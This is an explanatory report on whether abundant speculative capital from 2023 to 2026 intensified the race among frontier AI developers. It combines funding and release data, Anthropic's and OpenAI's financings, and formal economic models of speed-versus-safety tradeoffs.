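# Abundant speculative capital and the race among frontier AI developers

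## What a frontier AI race is and how money could speed it up

A frontier AI race is a contest among the companies that train the most capable AI models, in which each company works or releases models faster, or with less care, than it would if its rivals held back. From 2023 to 2026, these companies took in more money than any earlier group of start-ups and released new models at shorter and shorter intervals. The money may have made the companies hurry, as some commentators conclude, but a third factor may have driven both trends, or each may have reinforced the other.

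Four frontier AI developers released new models within three days in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. According to a graphic that circulated on X, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) repeated these figures for Chinese readers. "The money is moving just as fast," Patience (2026) wrote in *Edition 12* of an industry newsletter, citing a record European fundraising by the French developer Mistral. US private AI investment had reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

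IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that everyone was iterating faster and attributed part of that week's rush to people having just come back from their summer holidays.

### The developers and their sources of money

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *The Warring States Period*, a July 2026 essay for investors, counted five credible ones in the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. China also has frontier developers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

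Alphabet and Meta earn large profits from advertising and can pay for much of their AI work out of them. OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money from outside investors. The two companies received over 60% of the venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Venture capital is money that specialist funds invest in young companies in exchange for part ownership. The difference between the two groups has since narrowed a little. Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters by September 2026, and in November it sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, according to 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*. Chinese developers have less money and fewer advanced chips than either American group.

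This variety helps test whether cheap outside money makes companies hurry. If it does, the companies that depend on it should hurry more than the ones that don't. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Google and Meta watch what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company with no outside investors in its AI work can still speed up in response to a rival that has plenty of them.

### Equity, debt, cash flow and the cost of capital

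A company raises equity by selling shares, and it never has to repay the money. Its investors profit only if the shares rise in value, so the pressure on the company comes mostly from needing to show enough progress this year to sell shares at a higher price next year.

Debt is different because a loan comes with interest and a repayment date. Lenders gain nothing extra if the borrower does very well, and they can seize assets or force a bankruptcy if the borrower misses payments. A developer with heavy debts therefore needs income by particular dates, whatever the state of its research.

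Cash flow is what remains from a company's own sales after it has paid its bills. Managers can spend it without persuading an outsider to back each project, although shareholders may grumble and sell. Most large companies mix these sources. Invezz, a financial news site, described the big technology companies in October 2025 as paying mostly from cash flow while starting to borrow more. (It put OpenAI on the same list, which sits badly with the sums OpenAI was raising from investors.)

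Each kind of funding has a cost of capital, which is the return that investors or lenders demand for supplying it. Suppose a training run (the computation that produces one model) costs $1 billion, and the developer expects it to bring in $1.15 billion a year later. Investors who demand a 20% return want $1.2 billion back, so the run doesn't go ahead. If they demand only 10%, or $1.1 billion back, the run goes ahead with no change in the technology.

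Speculative capital here means money that investors supply because of expected future value rather than present earnings, on terms that would be hard to justify if those expectations fell. Anthropic's valuation before its share sale is one example. In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) set out what the company's prospectus would have to show to justify a price of $965 billion. Calling the capital speculative is not a criticism of the technology. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, argues that a bubble can form around a real phenomenon, and describes volatile, hype-driven capital as having attached itself to real progress in AI. Meta's data centres are also a bet on the future, but Meta can fund them largely with money it has already earned.

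### More activity and more racing

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less care, than a company would if its rivals were not doing the same. Identifying it requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done otherwise, which cannot be observed.

A hypothetical developer would release a model every 120 days without rivals, but competition shortens the interval by a quarter, to 90 days. When capital becomes cheap, the developer buys more chips and hires more people, and the interval drops to 60 days. An outsider can't tell from that interval alone whether racing has increased, because that depends on how often the developer would now release without rivals. If it would release every 80 days, competition still shortens the interval by a quarter, so the money has increased activity but not racing. If it would still release every 120 days, competition now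 shortens the interval by half, so racing has increased a great deal.

Other definitions skip this step. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as developers or states competing through rapid development and deployment for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk that they release unsafe systems. That is a reasonable description of the worry, but it builds the harm into the definition. Competition doesn't always make companies careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that fierce competition can produce too much or too little safety research, depending on how well such research pays compared with other kinds, and expects competition to encourage safety spending against many types of accident. (It thinks companies neglect the research that bears on rare catastrophes.)

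Some direct testimony suggests that companies are moving faster than they would choose to. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability improvement and wrote that this would take coordination across the industry and help from governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also says that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's dangers more acute. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) noted that such pleas were coming from the people with the strongest incentives to keep going. The pleas are weaker evidence than they seem, because a shared speed limit benefits the leading company, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that Anthropic was leading at the time.

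### Three positions on what money does

Karpf also bluntly states the position that **capital accelerates racing**, describing the industry as "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash", with few rules to restrain it. Money could speed up the race by funding new entrants, leaving developers with debts to service, bringing in investors with their own aims, or paying for larger training runs. If this position is right, racing should ease when capital becomes scarce or expensive.

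Part of the usual case that money speeds up the race supports only the narrower claim that money speeds up the technology. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter argues in a comment that AI progress depends on exponential growth in computing power and research, which in turn depend on exponential growth in investment and staff, so a crash would slow the technology itself. That is plausible, but companies could still cut corners to be first even if the technology advanced more slowly.

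The rival position is that developers race because of what they expect to gain by reaching their goal first, and that capital follows those expectations. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* defines as systems able to perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human levels. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* advises treating the developers as basically rational actors who believe that "winning the race to AGI is tantamount to deciding the fate of humanity". Developers who believe this will want to hurry at almost any interest rate.

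Meta is the most convenient example because it had the cash. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the greater risk (Fortune, 2025). He had made much the same argument in 2024, according to NBC DFW, saying that a company that fell behind would be out of position on the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. The belief therefore predates the 2025 funding boom. But Zuckerberg was defending very large spending, and his statements may reflect what shareholders would accept more than what motivated Meta. Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley’s AI investment bubble bursts?* predicts that after a crash, technology leaders would look for other ways to pay for their pursuit of AGI, as we would expect if belief drives the race.

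Capital and beliefs about AGI can also strengthen each other. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) describes expectations about AGI as stimulating both aggressive investment and rapid deployment, with competition for computing power and competition between models reinforcing each other. In that case, belief might determine how fast a developer wants to move, and capital how fast it can afford to. Separating their effects would require a case in which one changed and the other did not.

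A third position is that **plentiful capital can instead dampen racing**, because it removes the fear of running out of money. A start-up with six months of cash has to impress its next investor and may release whatever it has. With financial slack (funds beyond what it needs to survive and meet its obligations), the same company can afford to wait. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers some theoretical support for the idea that slack allows more care, but not that it reduces speed. In its model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they can also make its arrival safer when there are few companies. Meta fits this position poorly, since Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company's survival did not depend on its AI spending and still wanted to build aggressively.

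### Customers and countries

Competition for customers may be enough to explain frequent releases, without any theory of AGI or of finance. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, which *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) treated as a price war. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, in which AI models had a half-life of six weeks and most traffic ran on models less than two months old. A developer that releases nothing new for a few months can lose its customers, as it might in any business where switching is easy. IT之家 quotes Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame, as saying that the developers are fighting for shares of customers' budgets and want to look at least as quick as the others. Finance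 still matters, because Abbasi's argument applies especially to OpenAI and Anthropic as they prepared to go public, and because investors can pay for price cuts that sales alone would not cover.

Rivalry between the United States and China may also drive the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if both countries placed enormous value on reaching superintelligence first, they would probably leave less time for safety research and find it harder to cooperate on it. Amodei shares the concern about this rivalry, and wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead. This motive for racing could outlast a financial crash. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that AI companies short of private money might turn to defence and national security contracts, in which case the state would fund the race in place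 of private investors.

### Release cadence, training runs and testing windows

Nobody can observe racing directly, so the evidence has to come from things that racing would change. Three of them have a usable record.

**Release cadence** is the time between a developer's successive frontier models. The fall from 73 days to 18 overstates, or at least muddles, the change in cadence because the count pools two companies and several product lines. 新智元 offers Anthropic's Opus models as a sign of acceleration, yet the dates it gives (May 28, July 24 and September 22, 2026) are 57 and 60 days apart. The overall average fell because Anthropic was also releasing other models. Many releases don't advance the frontier. Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026) described that September's releases as mid-tier and cost-reduced models. 钛媒体 calls the trend "release inflation",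 with launches becoming a performance target.

Better tools can shorten the interval too. Amodei attributes the faster progress since the summer of 2026 primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research and development AI performs. According to company figures reported by 新智元, Claude could lead under 1% of that work by itself in February 2026 and 26% in August. Outsiders can't check this very well yet. METR, an evaluation group, had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Better tools also depend partly on money, since they run on chips that somebody has to buy. According to Second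 Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022.

Governments can also affect release dates. In July 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. A month later, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the frontier to a motor race under a yellow flag. The four-release week came two weeks after that. Several releases close together after a gap could be delayed models coming out at once, rather than a sign that developers were rushing.

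**Training-run scale** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. It responds to money more directly than the other two measures, but this makes it a weaker sign of racing, because a rich and patient developer would also train large models. A bigger run can take longer, so increasing scale may slow cadence. Developers can also compete through better methods instead of bigger runs, and single measures of training miss parts of the work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point about pretraining loss, which scores how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It leaves out the second stage, in which developers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model to write code, solve science problems and behave well.

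**The testing window** is the time between testers getting a near-final model and its release. It comes closest to measuring the "less care" half of the definition. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI worries about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list pressure to deploy before adequate testing among the factors that make every other AI risk worse. But the window can also shrink because testers have automated their work or because the new model differs little from one they already know, and it can lengthen because of a delay in official paperwork. It also excludes any safety work the developer did before giving testers the model.

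The measures are more informative together. If a developer releases models twice as often but its testers still get the same number of weeks for each one, better tools or more money could easily explain the change. If the testers also get less time per model, and their methods have not become faster, racing is the more likely explanation.

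## How much capital AI developers raised from 2023 to 2026, and at what price

This section covers how much money AI developers raised, when it arrived and what they gave up to get it, so that readers can compare the supply of money with release dates, training runs and testing windows. The broadest count covers all venture capital, not only the part that went to AI. KPMG, an accounting firm, compiles it each quarter from PitchBook's data. The figures below come from KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), except the one for the third quarter of 2026, which KPMG published later. The annual totals are sums of the quarterly figures.

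Global venture capital investment, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 165.9 | 180.6 | 198.1 | 206.2 | 751 |
| 2022 | 177.7 | 145.5 | 110.4 | 94.9 | 529 |
| 2023 | 105.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 362 |
| 2024 | 83.2 | 93.8 | 86.8 | 133.5 | 397 |
| 2025 | 129.4 | 127.5 | 120.1 | 131.2 | 508 |
| 2026 | 332.9 | 227.4 | 170.9 | – | 731 (nine months) |

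The race began during a slump in venture capital. Quarterly investment fell by more than half after its peak in late 2021, and stayed between $83 billion and $94 billion from spring 2023 to autumn 2024. OpenAI's rivals released many of their competitors to ChatGPT during this period, so a general glut of venture capital can't have started the race, though large technology companies were already funding part of it from their profits.

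In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) together raised $172 billion, more than half of all start-up funding worldwide. The remaining $161 billion, much of which also went to AI, was more than investors had put into all start-ups in any quarter from 2023 to 2025. By the third quarter, AI companies were receiving almost two-thirds of venture funding, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

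The series excludes money that companies raise on the stock exchange, so its fall from $332.9 billion to $170.9 billion over the following two quarters does not necessarily mean the market cooled. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, raised $85.7 billion on the stock exchange in June.

Quarterly totals are also less reliable than they look. In April 2026, KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) put the first two quarters of 2025 at $95.7 billion and $165.0 billion. Three months later, KPMG had revised them to $129.4 billion and $127.5 billion. Moving OpenAI's $40 billion round from the second quarter to the first would account for most of the change. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) reports Crunchbase's total for the first nine months of 2026 as $679 billion, about $50 billion below KPMG's.

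### The main financings of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Most of the amounts from 2025 onwards in the next table come from KPMG. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Global VC investment surges to $120 billion* reports KPMG's figures for the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's March 2026 valuation comes from Windows Report's *Anthropic Hits $965 Billion Valuation*, and Anthropic's February and May 2026 valuations come from Quartz (2026). The 2023 and 2024 entries and the 2025 valuations come from company statements or press reports at the time.

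| Date | Financing | Amount ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests in OpenAI | about 10 | about 29 |
| September 2023 | Amazon invests in Anthropic | up to 4 | undisclosed |
| May 2024 | xAI | 6 | 24 |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | 6.6 | 157 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | 40 | 300 |
| Third quarter 2025 | Anthropic | 13 | 183 |
| Third quarter 2025 | xAI | 10 | undisclosed |
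| First quarter 2026 | xAI | 20 | undisclosed |
| First quarter 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | no new money | 250 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 30 | 380 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | 122 | 852 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 65 | 965 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX share offering | 85.7 | 1,770 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, first part of a round | 11 | 1,250 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic share offering and private placement | 119.5 | about 1,500 |

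An announced amount isn't always new cash. According to Quartz, Anthropic's $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Microsoft's 2023 investment was to arrive over several years. SpaceX also builds rockets and runs satellites, so only part of its $85.7 billion can count as money for AI. It was valued at $1.77 trillion at the offering, but KPMG gives a figure of over $2 trillion, which probably reflects the jump once trading began.

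OpenAI's March 2026 round was 18 times the size of the one it completed in October 2024. It raised slightly more than Anthropic did in November in the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) on record.

### What the developers gave up for the money

The simplest measure of the price of equity capital is the share of the company that existing owners give up to raise it. By this measure, capital became much cheaper for Anthropic in the three months before its May round. The $65 billion it raised in May gave the new investors about 6.7% of the company, while the same amount at the earlier valuation would have given them roughly 15%.

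But Anthropic was also a much bigger business by May. Its revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $19 billion at an annual rate, so February's investors paid around 20 times revenue. In May, Anthropic put its annual rate at more than $47 billion, which makes the price about 21 times revenue. In November it was about 22 times, taking the third quarter's revenue as the base. Anthropic's valuation rose fourfold in nine months while the price of each dollar of revenue hardly moved. That looks less like investors losing their discipline than like investors applying the same rule to a company that kept growing. (It isn't quite that innocent. A company's growth normally slows as it gets larger, and investors would then usually pay less per dollar of revenue. They paid slightly more.)

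The developers also gave up little control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one share held through a company of the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Buyers still paid more than the price range Anthropic had first proposed, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026).

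### Why shares can be dear while interest rates are high

AI developers raised this capital while borrowing cost more than it had during the 2021 boom. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, held its policy rate near zero in 2021 and had raised it to between 5.25% and 5.5% by July 2023. It cut the rate in 2024 and 2025. In the first half of 2026 it kept the rate at 3.5% to 3.75%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of a report to Congress. On September 16, 2026, it raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point to fight inflation. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) gives the new range as 3.75% to 4%.

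The long-term government bond yield is a better guide for investors waiting for distant profits, because it is what they could earn over the same years with little risk. EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026) puts the ten-year yield at 5.29% at the end of September and 4.94% a month later. Anthropic sold its shares less than three weeks after that.

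Higher interest rates raise what lenders charge. They also lower share prices, because investors then demand a higher return. But for a fast-growing company, a change in expectations can outweigh this effect. Suppose investors expect a developer to be worth $3 trillion in five years and demand 10% a year. They will pay $1.86 trillion today (3 ÷ 1.10⁵). If interest rates rise and they demand 11%, the price drops about 4%, to $1.78 trillion. If a strong new model then persuades them that the company will be worth $4 trillion, they will pay $2.37 trillion even at the higher rate.

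A high share price can therefore mean that investors demand a low return or that they expect a great deal of growth, and outsiders can't tell which from the price alone. Racing theories treat both cases as cheap capital, but whether it seems cheap to managers depends on how their expectations compare with investors'. Managers who expect less than their investors do are selling shares for more than they think the shares are worth, so they have good reason to sell more. Managers who are convinced that they will build AGI might think a $965 billion valuation is far too low. They consider the capital expensive but raise it anyway because they think they would lose more by being late.

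There is little evidence that investors required a low return. Anthropic's valuation stayed at a steady multiple of its revenue, which suggests that the valuation rose because revenue grew, and the bond yields are evidence against a low required return. Equity was cheap for the leading developers in 2026 mainly because they could raise vast sums while giving up only small stakes and few votes.

### How speculative the money was

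The price investors paid for Anthropic can be compared with the earnings in its prospectus. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times that of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). For the first time, the company's operations brought in more cash than they used, by $3.9 billion, but it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months.

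Most of that loss, $72.4 billion, was a non-cash charge on convertible notes Anthropic had issued, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. As the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules make the company record the increase as a loss. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the rise in Anthropic's valuation. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $693 million.

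The amended prospectus added the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported these results:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating result | profit of $974 million | loss of $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

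The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charges for charitable donations. Anthropic said it returned to an operating loss mainly because it bought computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

At $1.5 trillion, buyers paid about 150 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter adjusted profit. If investors eventually value the company at 20 times profit, as they might a mature business, it would have to earn $75 billion a year to be worth what those buyers paid. That is more than its annualized revenue of $68 billion. The investment was therefore speculative, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it expected its costs to rise and its losses to continue.

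Anthropic's sales grew by almost half in three months, a pace that would more than quadruple them in a year. Speculating on Anthropic is therefore a different bet from backing OpenAI or xAI in 2023 and 2024, when investors had far less revenue to judge by. The bet goes wrong if growth keeps slowing as it did between the second and third quarters. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, on the assumption that growth won't keep slowing.

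### Anthropic's record offering and OpenAI's unfilled round

By the end of 2026 investors no longer treated the two leading start-ups alike. Anthropic closed its offering on November 20 after selling the public $93.5 billion of shares, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic hardly needed the money to get through the year, since it already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

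OpenAI had meanwhile opened a round in September, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. Days later it cut the amount to $20 billion. It received about $11 billion on November 6, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. On December 1 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, said that no wealthy client had shown interest.

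Interest rates can't explain the difference, since both companies faced the same ones. Growth probably explains a good part of it. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in the third quarter, up 77% on the year before, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen more than tenfold. Yet OpenAI was asking for 25 times revenue, and Anthropic got 22. (The OpenAI figure is a press report of "net" revenue, and the two companies may count sales through partners differently, so the comparison is rough.)

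How easily investors can sell their shares also matters. A buyer of Anthropic's listed stock can sell it the next day, but OpenAI's investors may have to wait until the company goes public, which it now plans to do in 2027. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) also describes a sharp fall in AI stocks on the day of OpenAI's first deadline, as investors wondered whether spending on data centres would pay off. These doubts affected Anthropic somewhat too, as its valuation fell short of the $2 trillion initially expected.

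OpenAI does not seem to have been starved of capital. The $11 billion it did raise was more than its entire October 2024 round. At the start of December it was still holding out for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% above that of March, when it had raised $122 billion. A company desperate for cash would probably have lowered its price again.

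## What formal models say about money, number of developers, speed and safety

Whether this much capital makes developers race harder depends partly on how a race works. Economists have modelled races since the 1970s, at first between companies trying to patent the same invention. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each company decides once how much to spend on research. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely, and the first company to succeed takes the whole prize. Extra rivals make each company spend less, because it is less likely to win, but the discovery tends to come sooner because more companies are looking for it. In 1980, Lee and Wilde changed one assumption, so that companies pay for research as they go and stop once somebody has won. With that change, each company spends more when it has more rivals.

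*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that these older models leave out a danger that research creates for every company at once. A company that loses an AI race not only wastes its research budget, as it would in a patent race, but may also suffer from a disaster that the winner causes.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger as a competition between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, towards each other,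 which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, n teams each choose a safety level of µ/(en), where e is enmity, or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity is halved, two teams take every precaution. At the original enmity, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67% if every team knows every team's capability.

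Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the formula gives a 4.7% risk for two teams and 4.0% for five.

The teams in this model have no budgets. Money could still affect the risk by creating more teams or by increasing µ. A higher µ would make skimping on safety less useful for getting ahead. More teams and a higher µ would usually change the risk in opposite directions.

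### A toy race with budgets

A toy example illustrates what happens when labs have money to divide between speed and safety. Each of N labs has a budget R. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. The winner causes a catastrophe with probability d, the fraction of its budget it spent on speed. A safe win is worth V to the winner, and every lab loses L if there is a catastrophe.

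Suppose every lab spends the same share d on speed, and one lab considers raising its share by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε(N−1)/(N²d), and each extra win is worth (1−d)V on average, because the win is safe with probability 1−d. (Taking a win from a rival doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, since the rival would have won with the same risk.) But the lab had a 1/N chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of losing the prize and paying L as well. The labs stop adjusting when the gain equals the cost:

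(N−1)(1−d)V / (N²d) = (V+L) / N

This rearranges to:

d = k/(1+k), where k = ((N−1)/N) × V/(V+L)

If the value of a safe win (V) equals the loss from a catastrophe (L), two labs each spend 20% of their budgets on speed, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. The risk rises to 28.6% if there are five labs, or if there are still two but V is four times L. A larger prize can therefore raise the risk as much as three more labs would, and an outsider who saw only the increase couldn't tell which had happened.

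The effect of entry also shrinks quickly as more labs join. With V = L, a third lab adds 5 percentage points to the risk, but a sixth adds less than 1, and the risk never exceeds 33.3% however many labs enter.

The budget R doesn't appear in the formula. If investors double every lab's budget, spending on speed and spending on safety both double and d stays the same, so the labs do more without racing harder. Spreading the same money over more labs does increase spending on speed. If two labs share $10 billion equally, they spend $2 billion of it on speed in total, compared with $2.86 billion if five labs share it.

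The example simplifies a great deal. It assumes that the labs are identical and can't go bankrupt, and that risk depends on the share of the budget that goes to safety rather than on the amount. Its most important simplification is that the labs care who wins but not when, so a lab without rivals would spend almost nothing on speed.

### Why more money can make the race safer or more dangerous

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues includes the date when AGI arrives. Firms in this model also divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of "doom" if AGI arrives. Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only up to a critical number of firms. Above that number, larger budgets increase the risk, and AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves.

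Firms may race even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning applies in the toy race. With V = L and five labs, each lab loses 0.14 V on average. A lab that stopped spending on speed while the other four carried on would lose 0.29 V on average, because it would give up its chance at the prize and still face the risk of catastrophe.

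Adding a date to the toy race also suggests why the effect of money changes sign. Suppose a lab that spent its whole budget on speed would reach AGI in five years on average, and that labs discount the future at 10% a year. Discounting multiplies every payoff by X/(r+X), where X is the labs' total speed and r is the discount rate. With V = L, the risk of catastrophe is then:

| Number of labs | Original budgets | Doubled budgets |
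| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 27.8% |

With one or two labs, AGI is worth having on average, so impatient labs have a reason to spend on speed. Bigger budgets weaken that reason, because AGI will arrive soon anyway and the labs gain less by bringing the date forward, so they can shift some of the budget towards safety. With five labs, AGI is bad for them on average, so each has a reason to delay it. Bigger budgets weaken that reason too, because AGI will arrive soon whatever one lab does, and the labs shift towards speed. With three labs, AGI is worth zero to them on average, and the size of the budget doesn't affect the risk.

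This isn't the economists' own model, but the sign changes for the same reason they give, at the point where AGI stops being worth having. In the toy race, that happens at 2 + V/L labs. The number is three if V = L and six if V is four times L. Five American companies, one investor's count of the credible frontier developers in 2026, could therefore be too many or few enough, depending on how the companies weigh winning against a catastrophe. (Chinese developers would raise the count.)

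The table also shows how much of the risk comes from rivalry. At the original budgets, two labs run 2.5 percentage points more risk than a lab with no rivals. Doubling the budgets widens that gap to 4.1 points, even though it reduces the total risk. Someone who measures only accidents could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about a funding round from someone who measures only corner-cutting.

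The effects are small in this example, and a policy based on them would need better numbers. Still, Dziuda's proposal to UChicago Harris follows the same logic. It would limit the number of competitors, then support the remaining ones so that they can afford both safety and progress. Cutting off funding for a race between two or three firms could backfire.

### Whether more competitors always mean more danger

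In a model by Polborn (2025), one of Dziuda's two co-authors, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All the competitors choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels can last. A newcomer's attitude to risk might therefore matter more than the addition of another company.

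Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead companies to deploy too early when being first pays, especially if their technologies are similar. It can also lead them to wait for a rival to try the technology and reveal its dangers, so that too few enter. Cheap capital would reduce this waiting if it persuaded a company to go first, but it could also make premature deployment worse.

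These models disagree partly because they treat the catastrophe differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats it as a loss that everyone shares, so the loss cancels out of each competitor's decision and each acts on its fear of being beaten. In the toy race, the loss does affect decisions, because a lab's caution makes its own victory safer. With two labs, raising the loss L from V to four times V cuts the risk from 20% to 9%. Warnings about catastrophe can therefore slow a developer down only if it believes that its own caution reduces the risk.

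### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much the prize contributes to speed. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain, and going slower gives safety researchers more time to prevent one.

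| | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that would be best for the three labs together, not counting effects on customers or the rest of society.

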